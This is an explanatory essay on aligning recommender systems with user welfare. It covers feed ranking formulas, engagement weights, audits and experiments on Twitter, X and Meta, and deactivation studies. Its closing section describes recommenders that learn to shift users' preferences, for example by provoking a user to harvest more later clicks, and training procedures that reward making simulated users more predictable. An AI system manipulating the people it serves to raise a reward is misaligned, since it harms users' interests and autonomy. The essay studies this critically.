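# Aligning recommender systems with user welfare in the age of generative AI

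## How recommender systems work and what it means to align them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders a few items for a user from a very large collection. Such systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. Search engines are similar but start from a query, whereas recommender systems mostly work without one, using data about the user, the items and the current context.

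Amazon ran the first widely known recommender on the web in the late 1990s. It suggested products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social media platforms were late to adopt recommenders, and Twitter ordered its feed by time until 2016, the year the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, an app built around a recommender. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

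Most large recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. People click on many things that do them no good, so the ranking that gets the most engagement can differ from the one that would be best for the user. Aligning a recommender with user welfare means narrowing that difference. Generative AI gives platforms stronger ways to win engagement, but it also gives designers new ways to find out what users would prefer.

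### One request through a feed

X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its main feed, "For You". The accompanying description lists the stages between a user opening the app and posts appearing (X, 2026).

The server first fetches the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares, together with the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidates from two places. One is a store of recent posts by those accounts. The other is everything else on the network, which the server searches with what engineers call a two-tower model. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a vector $u$, a list of numbers. A second network turns each post $i$ into a vector $v_i$ of the same length. The server keeps the posts with the largest dot product

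$$u \cdot v_i = \sum_k u_k v_{ik},$$

which is high when the two lists are large in the same places. Meta (2023) describes the same design for Instagram's Explore page. This stage can afford to be crude, because it only has to cut the stock down. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a survey by academics and platform employees, put the typical reduction at billions of items to somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand.

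Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords. The remaining posts go to the ranking model. At X, this is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which engineers adapted from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. For each post, it predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Most are favourable, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or pausing to read. The four unfavourable actions are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A post's predicted probabilities don't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

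A weighted sum turns the probabilities into a single ranking score. The server lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the posts by score, and takes the top of the list. Another filter then removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. Steps like these that compare already selected items with one another, for variety or some other second criterion, are called reranking.

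As the user scrolls, the platform logs what happens to each post and uses these logs in the next round of training. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like for the first post and no reaction to the eighth reflect position as well as taste, and engineers have to separate the two. The logs also contain reactions only to items that some earlier version of the system selected. Platforms, TikTok more than most, therefore mix in some unfamiliar material to learn whether the user might like it.

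### The ranking score

For a user $u$ and an item $i$, the score has the form

$$S(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item, and $w_a$ is the weight that the company gives to the action. The model learns the probabilities from data. People set the weights.

How a feed ranks posts depends heavily on the weight it gives each signal. Suppose a feed ranks two posts by counting only likes, with weight 1, and replies, with weight 10.

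| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's update | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
| An insulting political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65 |

The insult goes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the friend's update. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a kind one. If the company lowered the weight on replies, the order would turn round at a weight of 3, where both posts score 0.23. It could also leave that weight alone and add a penalty. If the insult had a 0.01 chance of drawing a report, and the friend's update none, a weight on reports below −35 would be enough to put the friend first. (The probabilities here are generous. On most platforms, by Narayanan's account, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over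 one in twenty.)

Real weights have been about as lopsided. In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan pieced the formula together from documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. The score was a weighted sum of the kind above, which Facebook then adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high.

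The code Twitter first released in 2023 put a high weight on predicted negative feedback. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan welcomed this because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they do not want, but he warned that platforms change such weights often. X published a newer set in August 2026. Kumari (2026), in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the release includes the parameters that weigh the signals but leaves out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade-press article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like in the published configuration.

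The choice of which actions to count matters as much as the weights. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and uploaders responded with sexualised and misleading thumbnails. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time, so a click followed by one minute of viewing counts as one minute.

### Engagement and preference

A company's real aims may be revenue, satisfied users or civic benefit, but Narayanan argues that these aims can't help a program decide which post to show a given person at a given moment, because nobody can trace a yearly outcome back to one post. Platforms rank by engagement because it can be measured immediately for every item. Stray and colleagues define engagement as the set of behaviours that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform and that people take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By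 this definition, engagement is a proxy for value, and how good a proxy it is has to be measured.

The case for using engagement as a guide to users' interests rests on revealed preference, the idea from economics that what people do shows what they want. On this view, someone who says they want documentaries but watches car crashes wants car crashes. The inference has some force, since saying you want something takes little effort and people do flatter themselves. But it assumes that people know what is on offer and choose with some care, and a feed gives them little opportunity to do either. Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons why behaviour can differ from underlying preference. Behaviour can also mislead for more mundane reasons. If older users read more slowly, for example, a system that treats reading time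 as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches instead of thumbs-up and survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more completed watches. Narayanan notes that the whole industry has moved over time towards feedback that requires almost no action from the user, such as how long a thumb rests before the next swipe. Such feedback records fast, automatic reactions and very little judgment. His example is a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the woman giving it does not look like a stereotypical expert, but lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching.

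Stated preference is what users say they want or value when asked. Facebook, for example, has surveyed users on whether individual posts were worth their time, and some companies train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Stated preferences have their own weaknesses, since few people answer, the wording affects the results, and respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. Actions such as a thumbs-down or a tap on "not interested" fall between behaviour and stated preference, because the user acts in order to instruct the system.

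### What is good for the user

Welfare is how well the user's life goes, which differs from both kinds of preference. Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. In the first, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. In the second, it goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences the person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The third lists objective goods, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

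Suppose a man opens a video app at nine in the evening, planning to watch for ten minutes, and stays for three hours. He enjoys nearly all of it, but the next morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed.

If welfare is felt experience, the evening probably did him good, since he had three pleasant hours and only one groggy morning. A defender of this account could still fault the app by arguing that an ordinary evening and a rested day would have felt better in total. His regret would matter only to the extent that it felt bad.

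On the informed-preference account, what matters is what he would have chosen at nine o'clock had he known how the night would go. If he would have chosen to go to bed, the evening was a loss, however pleasant. His regret is evidence about that choice, but not proof. He may be repeating what he thinks a responsible adult ought to say, and he might do the same again even knowing the outcome. If the app helped form his preferences, satisfying them is also a poor test of the app.

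Someone who believes in objective goods would judge a viewer's three hours of videos by what they contained and what they displaced. If he lost sleep watching pranks, he gained nothing lasting, whereas videos on the history of Rome would have taught him something, even if he enjoyed and regretted them just as much.

The app would also behave differently under each account. Under felt experience, it would show him more of the videos he enjoys, perhaps stopping before he gets tired. Under informed preference, it would ask him the next day and trust his answer over his watch time. Under objective goods, it might move the Roman history up although he never asked for it. The objection from paternalism is strongest here, because somebody at the company would have to draw up the list of goods. Stray and colleagues give a case in which that objection looks weaker. A platform can infer that a user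 has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether it is reasonable, or even obligatory, to withhold the videos the user is asking for, but leave the question open.

Watch time counts the evening as a success whichever account of welfare is right. Much of the practical work on alignment can go ahead without settling which one is, because a feed that its users do not enjoy, would not choose on reflection and learn nothing from is bad on every account. Designers can remove such cases without taking sides. The accounts differ on pleasures that people regret and on things that are good for people who do not want them. In those cases, choosing a measure favors one account over another, whether or not anyone argues for it.

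Stray and colleagues also find little consensus on a definition among researchers who measure well-being. Governments long used objective proxies such as employment and low crime, while newer surveys ask people how far they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent". The answers mix mood, ambition and circumstance, and fit none of the three accounts exactly. A ranking team can measure how a change affects clicks within days, but the outcomes that matter for well-being take months or years to appear. Stray and colleagues count measuring and optimising these outcomes among the field's major open problems.

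### What "aligned" has meant

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) defines a better-aligned recommender chiefly as one that optimises for what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate", which turns the informed-preference account into a design goal. It adds the practical conditions that supervising the system should take the user little effort and that the system should carry less risk of strong undesired effects, such as showing someone traumatising material.

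No log contains what a user would want after deliberation, so a working system needs an observable substitute, such as a survey answer, a rating given the next day, or the user's own description of their aims. Each substitute introduces its own errors. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) kept informed, deliberative judgment as a direction for research, but they started from cases in which companies had already modified real recommenders to serve particular human values.

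*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* took that second approach much further. Stray and colleagues merged four earlier lists of values, then presented the draft to a workshop of about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. After several rounds of editing, they had 32 values grouped under six themes.

| Theme | Values |
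|---|---|
| Usefulness | usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
| Well-being | well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition; self-expression; care and empathy; personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness; accessibility; transparency; accountability |
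| Public discourse | accuracy; diversity; knowledge; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | safety and security |
| Societal values | progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

The list is not meant to be universal. Nearly all the workshop's participants lived in the United States, a bias that the organisers anticipated and tried to offset with sources from African philosophy and feminist ethics. Privacy, control and transparency seem to matter largely because they serve more basic principles on the list, such as autonomy and justice. The entries also conflict. For example, a platform that guessed at a user's undiagnosed illness might help that user but would intrude on their privacy.

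So the list works as a map of what could be at stake. It does not rank the values, and Stray and colleagues say plainly that choosing among them, with everyone's needs in view, remains a major open problem. What they do describe is how a value gets into a feed once someone has chosen it. For diversity of viewpoint in news, a team would write a description that human raters can apply, collect their ratings, train a model to predict them, add the prediction to the ranking procedure, test the change on a small share of users, and set limits on how far later changes may erode it. In terms of the formula, the score gains terms that have nothing to do with engagement:

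$$S(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i) + \sum_k c_k \, q_k(u,i),$$

where $q_k$ is a model's estimate of how far the item serves value $k$ and $c_k$ is the weight on that value. (Diversity belongs to a whole list of items, so a real system has to score lists or apply the term in reranking.) When engagement falls as a result, as it sometimes does, teams inside the company negotiate over how much of a fall is acceptable.

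Much of the lower half of the table concerns people other than the user. Jannach and Bauer, in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, likewise separate the effects of recommenders on consumers, businesses and society, which is useful because these effects can conflict. A person who enjoys false stories about an election, never regrets them and never suffers from believing them may lose little on the first two accounts of welfare, while others are harmed. Conversely, a feed heavy with civic information might serve a democracy but bore its readers.

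The separation also limits what platforms can learn from experiments. They test changes by giving a new version to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. This works only if one user's behaviour does not depend on what another user sees. Harm to an election or to public health affects both groups alike, so, as Narayanan points out, even a test that ran for years might find no difference between them. Claims about user welfare are therefore easier to check than claims about society, and evidence for one kind does not support the other.

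### Where generative AI enters

Generative AI affects recommender systems at three points, the first of which is prediction. The transformer in X's feed now estimates $P(a \mid u,i)$, and X reports that its engineers have removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules, so the model infers relevance from the sequence of a user's past actions. Better prediction does not by itself change the weights. In the two-post example, a more accurate model would predict with more confidence that the insult will draw replies.

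In every stage described so far, the recommender works with items that people have made, so the worst it can do is choose badly among them. Generative models can also produce posts, pictures, videos and advertisements on request. The supply of items then has no fixed limit, and a company can tailor the item itself to a user's predicted reaction.

Finally, a model can talk with the user. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender to which people could describe long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, in ordinary language. Language models make this possible, providing a much richer source of stated preferences than a thumbs-down. However, a model can also use these conversations to try to change the user's mind.

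## How far engagement differs from user welfare

A man who opens a video app meaning to watch for ten minutes and stays for three hours looks the same in the platform's logs as a man who meant to stay for three hours and was glad he did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this ambiguity mathematically. It assumes a platform that aims only to make its users better off, so the pursuit of advertising revenue can't explain whatever goes wrong. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

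### One session, two selves

The user in the model meets a stream of items one at a time, and two decision-makers share control of the scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive one system 1 and the reflective one system 2. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without stopping to think. The reflective self gets to decide whether to leave only when an item lacks that appeal. Four quantities describe the situation:

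- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once its interest runs out, further items are worth nothing to it.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, a property the paper calls "moreishness".

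A visit then has two phases. The user stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that the user would like to leave but has to wait for an item without impulsive appeal. The wait lasts another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ in lost time. Adding the phases gives the expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

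The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows how visits tend to go and stays away if the expected benefit is negative, in which case engagement and user welfare are both zero.

The platform observes $T$ but never $S$. Suppose an item is worth 2 to an interested user and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
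| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

One of the changes doubles what the user gets out of a visit, and the other reduces it to zero. Both double the length of a session, so a company that tested them on session length would approve both.

The bottom row also illustrates the paper's main result. If a platform can change only $p$, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net benefit. As long as the user gains anything from visiting, raising $p$ slightly makes the session longer, so a platform that maximises session length keeps raising $p$ until the net benefit reaches zero. If it raises $p$ any further, the user quits. This looks baffling to the company, which sees engagement climb steadily before its most engaged users delete their accounts.

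When $q = 0$, the user came for a single item and consumes the rest only on impulse, so the expected number of items is $1/(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected number from 2 to 10, although the items are no better. If the item the user came for is worth 12 and the time spent on each item still subtracts 1, the net benefit falls from 10 to 2. At $p = 11/12$, the expected number of items is 12 and the net benefit is zero.

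Impulsive appeal does no harm in itself. Funny or beautiful items may be both harder to resist and more worth seeing, and Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting $\bar v$ rise with $p$. With $q = 0.8$ and $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$, the user does best at $p = 0.5$, seeing six items for a net benefit of 6, compared with 5 when nothing appeals to impulse. Sessions are longest at a $p$ of about 0.9, where the user sees between 13 and 14 items and again gains nothing. Raising $p$ to increase engagement therefore also benefits the user until $p$ reaches 0.5.

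The model assumes a view of welfare in which only the reflective self's values count towards $S$, and any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra items does not. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about this, and treat the reflective preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Someone who thinks welfare is felt experience would include that pleasure, which would make the result in the bottom row of the table less bad. The model also can't show how large the problem is on any real platform, since nobody can read $p$ and $q$ off a session log. It does establish that longer sessions alone are no evidence that users are better off. A platform needs other data for that, most obviously what users say.

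### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's engagement ranking with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users who each followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered each participant's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they judged what its author was feeling, reported their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological leaning, any hostility towards a political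 out-group, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The chronological feed is a useful baseline because people choose whom they follow. If a user's algorithmic feed is full of angry tweets only because they follow angry people, their chronological feed should be full of angry tweets too.

The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves it to about the 69th.

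| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Readers want to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

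The feed made readers feel more of every emotion, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies test whether their rankings bring users back. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answered the questions about the tweets in place of the participants.

The bottom row matters most for welfare. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. If time spent tracked what people want, they should also have asked for more of the tweets that the ranking chose. Across all tweets, they preferred the ranking's selection by only 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The ranking therefore departed further from users' stated wishes on politics than it did across tweets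 overall.

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

The drawback was that what readers asked for amounted to hearing less from their political opponents. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing opponents' tweets. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made readers feel about either side.

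The small pool of tweets may partly explain that result. The engagement ranking had picked half of the available tweets, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group, hostile content dropped sharply and readers did not see more of their own side than before.

The audit has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged every tweet in turn, whereas people on a real feed scroll past most of them. The audit also compares the two feeds at only one moment. By 2023 Twitter had been ranking by engagement for seven years, during which users found accounts to follow through the ranking and learned which kinds of tweets it promoted. The ranking had therefore already had some influence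 on the chronological feed, so the comparison may understate its total effect.

A newer study suggests that the mismatch arises in replies. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, while the posts that the algorithm was most likely to amplify tended to clash with them. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the meaningful misalignment showed up in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) is therefore too broad in saying that users are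 more likely to engage with content they disagree with. People mostly like and repost things they agree with and use replies to argue with things they don't, and the ranking seems to be influenced more by the arguments.

This is the same problem as the insulting post with a high reply weight. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, more or less confirmed it in August 2026, when he wrote that the company's reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. He said that a month earlier X had multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is his own, and the study was observational, so neither proves how much of the mismatch comes from replies. But if Bier is roughly right, X removed a good part of the problem by changing one weight.

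### Switching the ranking off

An audit shows what a ranking selects, but measuring how the ranking affects people requires changing it for some of them and tracking the results over time. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment during the 2020 American election for *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. With Meta's cooperation, they moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds.

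Guess and colleagues report that people in the chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Three companion experiments at Meta limited reshares, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of all four experiments on polarization and other political attitudes as "robust null effects".

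The fall in time spent is hard to interpret, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues give. The chronological feed may have been easier to stop using, which would be a gain, or it may have been duller. The rise in untrustworthy content is a reason not to treat a chronological feed as the healthy alternative. Sorting by time gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and it measures value to the user no better than sorting by predicted clicks does.

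Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and three co-authors ran an experiment on X in 2023, without the company's help, and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, they recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, so the team could observe the effects of switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

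Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that people who switched to the feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They were also less likely to cut back on using X. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers detected no change in affective polarization or party identification from switching the algorithm on or off.

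The team's explanation for the asymmetry, as summarised in the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), is that the algorithm led people to follow right-wing activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If that's right, the Meta results are less reassuring. Those experiments only turned the ranking off, and their participants had already used it for years. A null result is therefore equally consistent with the ranking never having mattered and with it having already influenced which friends and accounts people had added.

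The result could also depend on who was studied. The team could switch the algorithm on only for the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, a minority that may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond. The philosopher Belén Laspra, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), raises this concern but still judges the study among the most solid experimental evidence on the question. Another, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, cautions that ranking by engagement could amplify different politics in other countries, depending on who posts there and who follows them.

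The result matters less for user welfare than the headlines suggest. A change of opinion on Ukraine is neither good nor bad for the person who changes their mind, unless welfare includes having true beliefs, in which case one has to say which opinion is true. The result does show that a few weeks of engagement ranking can change something people care about without their asking for it.

### Leaving the platform

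The bluntest test is to take away the whole platform and measure users' well-being. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Hunt Allcott and co-authors found in 2020 that deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections improved people's subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). In a 2025 paper on deactivation before the 2020 election, Allcott and co-authors found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by roughly 0.06 SD. A study of Facebook's spread across American college campuses between 2004 and 2006 found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD as the site arrived.

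An improvement of 0.09 would move a person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 54th. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite a trial in which access to a mindfulness app reduced an index of anxiety and depression by 0.46 after four weeks. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but giving up Facebook seems to help people much less than meditating does.

These gains are small, but they conflict with one part of the Kleinberg model. In that model, the reflective self accurately predicts the value of a visit and stays away if that value is negative, so removing the platform could never make it better off. If deactivation does make people better off on average, then either many of them overestimate what they will get from the next visit, or they keep coming for reasons the model leaves out, such as not wanting to miss what their friends are discussing. It is also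 possible that well-being surveys measure something other than what the reflective self cares about. The problem gets worse without the assumption of accurate prediction. A platform that maximises session length would no longer have to stop at the point where users gain nothing, because some of them would keep visiting even when it made them worse off.

Deactivation is weak evidence about ranking in particular, however, because a person who leaves Facebook loses the groups, event invitations and news of friends as well as the feed. The feed could be doing considerable harm that those other things partly offset, or the harm could come from something that no change in ranking would fix, such as comparing one's life with other people's. The net figure can't separate these possibilities. It would be risky to guess, because when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users for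 six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD.

### How much the sceptics are right about

A sceptic could accept every figure so far and still doubt that the effects matter much, because they shrink between the feed and the person. In the Milli audit, political authors' anger rose by 0.75 and readers' own anger by 0.37, while readers' view of the other side fell by 0.17 right after reading. At Meta, months on a different feed did not detectably change how people felt about the other side. These numbers come from different platforms and years, so the sequence is only suggestive. But the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which introduces an interview with Andrew Guess about the Meta studies, reasonably says that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

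Like other platform tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups alike. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes one such effect, in which ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the posts available to every reader gradually change as a result. People with a chronological feed still read posts written for the ranked one. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, so we shouldn't assume that it is large.

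The sceptic also argues that people seek out much of what they see. Milli and colleagues cite later studies which found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many commentators had believed that recommendations drew viewers step by step towards political extremism. Such demand explains a good deal of what is in anyone's feed, but not the difference between the two Twitter feeds in the audit, since both belonged to the same people with the same lists of followed accounts. People who follow a mixture of accounts might still prefer the angrier posts and have no way to say so except by engaging. To check this, Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet, and for political tweets their answers showed the opposite preference.

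It is unclear how much these answers are worth, since a participant who says no to a tweet may be reporting a considered judgment or may just dislike being contradicted. Whether the stated-preference feed was better for users also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is felt experience, the feed was an improvement, since people were happier and less angry reading it. If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge, losing most of their opponents' tweets might well have harmed users, though how much depends on whether those tweets contained anything except abuse. If welfare depends on informed preferences, the result is unclear, because nobody told participants whose posts would disappear if the platform did as they asked, and some would presumably have changed their answers had they known.

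## How a recommender can come to change its users' preferences

It is easiest to check whether a feed gives people what they want if their wants stay the same while they use it. In the X experiment, though, a few weeks of the algorithmic feed changed some people's political priorities. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. Some shift is unavoidable because people react to what they see. But a recommender that plans over many sessions may also be able to get more clicks by turning users who click less into users who click more.

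### Why changing the user can pay

A feed that ranks each post by the predicted reactions to that post takes no account of next week's clicks. Reinforcement learning, which YouTube and Meta have both explored for recommendation, trains a system by trial and error to collect as much as it can over a whole series of decisions. The designer has to define three things:

- The state is the information the system has when it decides, usually a record of the user's recent behaviour.
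- The action is the item or set of items it shows.
- The reward is a number that depends on what happens next, typically 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The user's preferences are not part of these definitions and matter only through their effect on clicks.

Suppose a man clicks once in half of his sessions and not at all in the rest. The system can show him his usual mix, which leaves his preferences unchanged, or it can fill one session with provocative material. He ignores all of that material, but it makes him easier to provoke, and he clicks once in 80% of his later sessions. Over ten sessions, the usual mix gets 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, while starting with the provocative session gets 0 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.2.

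| Sessions counted | Clicks if left alone | Clicks if changed in the first session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

A system that counts clicks over only one or two sessions will not provoke him. Over three or more sessions, changing him yields more clicks, and starting early yields more than waiting. With ten sessions to go, provoking him now yields 7.2 clicks, while an ordinary session followed by a provocative one yields 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.9. The system can learn this without a theory of anger by trying both actions often enough and tracking the clicks that follow.

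*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the user yields more reward per session after the change than any policy could get without it, changing the user is optimal for every system that plans far enough ahead. The reward lost while changing the user only affects how far ahead the system must plan. If it took 100 sessions without a click to bring the man from 0.5 to 0.8, the system would still make up the lost clicks by session 267, or after about three months for someone who opens the app three times a day.

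### What happened to simulated users

Planning can also happen outside the recommender, in a procedure that selects among recommenders and rewards their long-run effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this case. A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also if its users become easier to predict, because their interests narrow or because the unpredictable ones leave. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learning method does not act on it. They investigated whether a seemingly harmless change to training could make the system act on it.

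Their simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network predicted which article that user would click, and the simulation showed its top choice. By design, seeing an article made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The researchers first trained networks in the ordinary way, by correcting their errors. They then added population-based training, in which twenty networks ran side by side and, every ten steps, copies of the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate ones.

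This made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. The extra drift appeared only in networks that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from the effect.

The researchers had not changed the measure of success. Networks that happened to make their users more predictable scored better, so the procedure copied them. A company that tries several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one that brings the most people back does something similar by hand. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case, but it is probably the most likely way for the problem to arise in feeds that rank each post separately.

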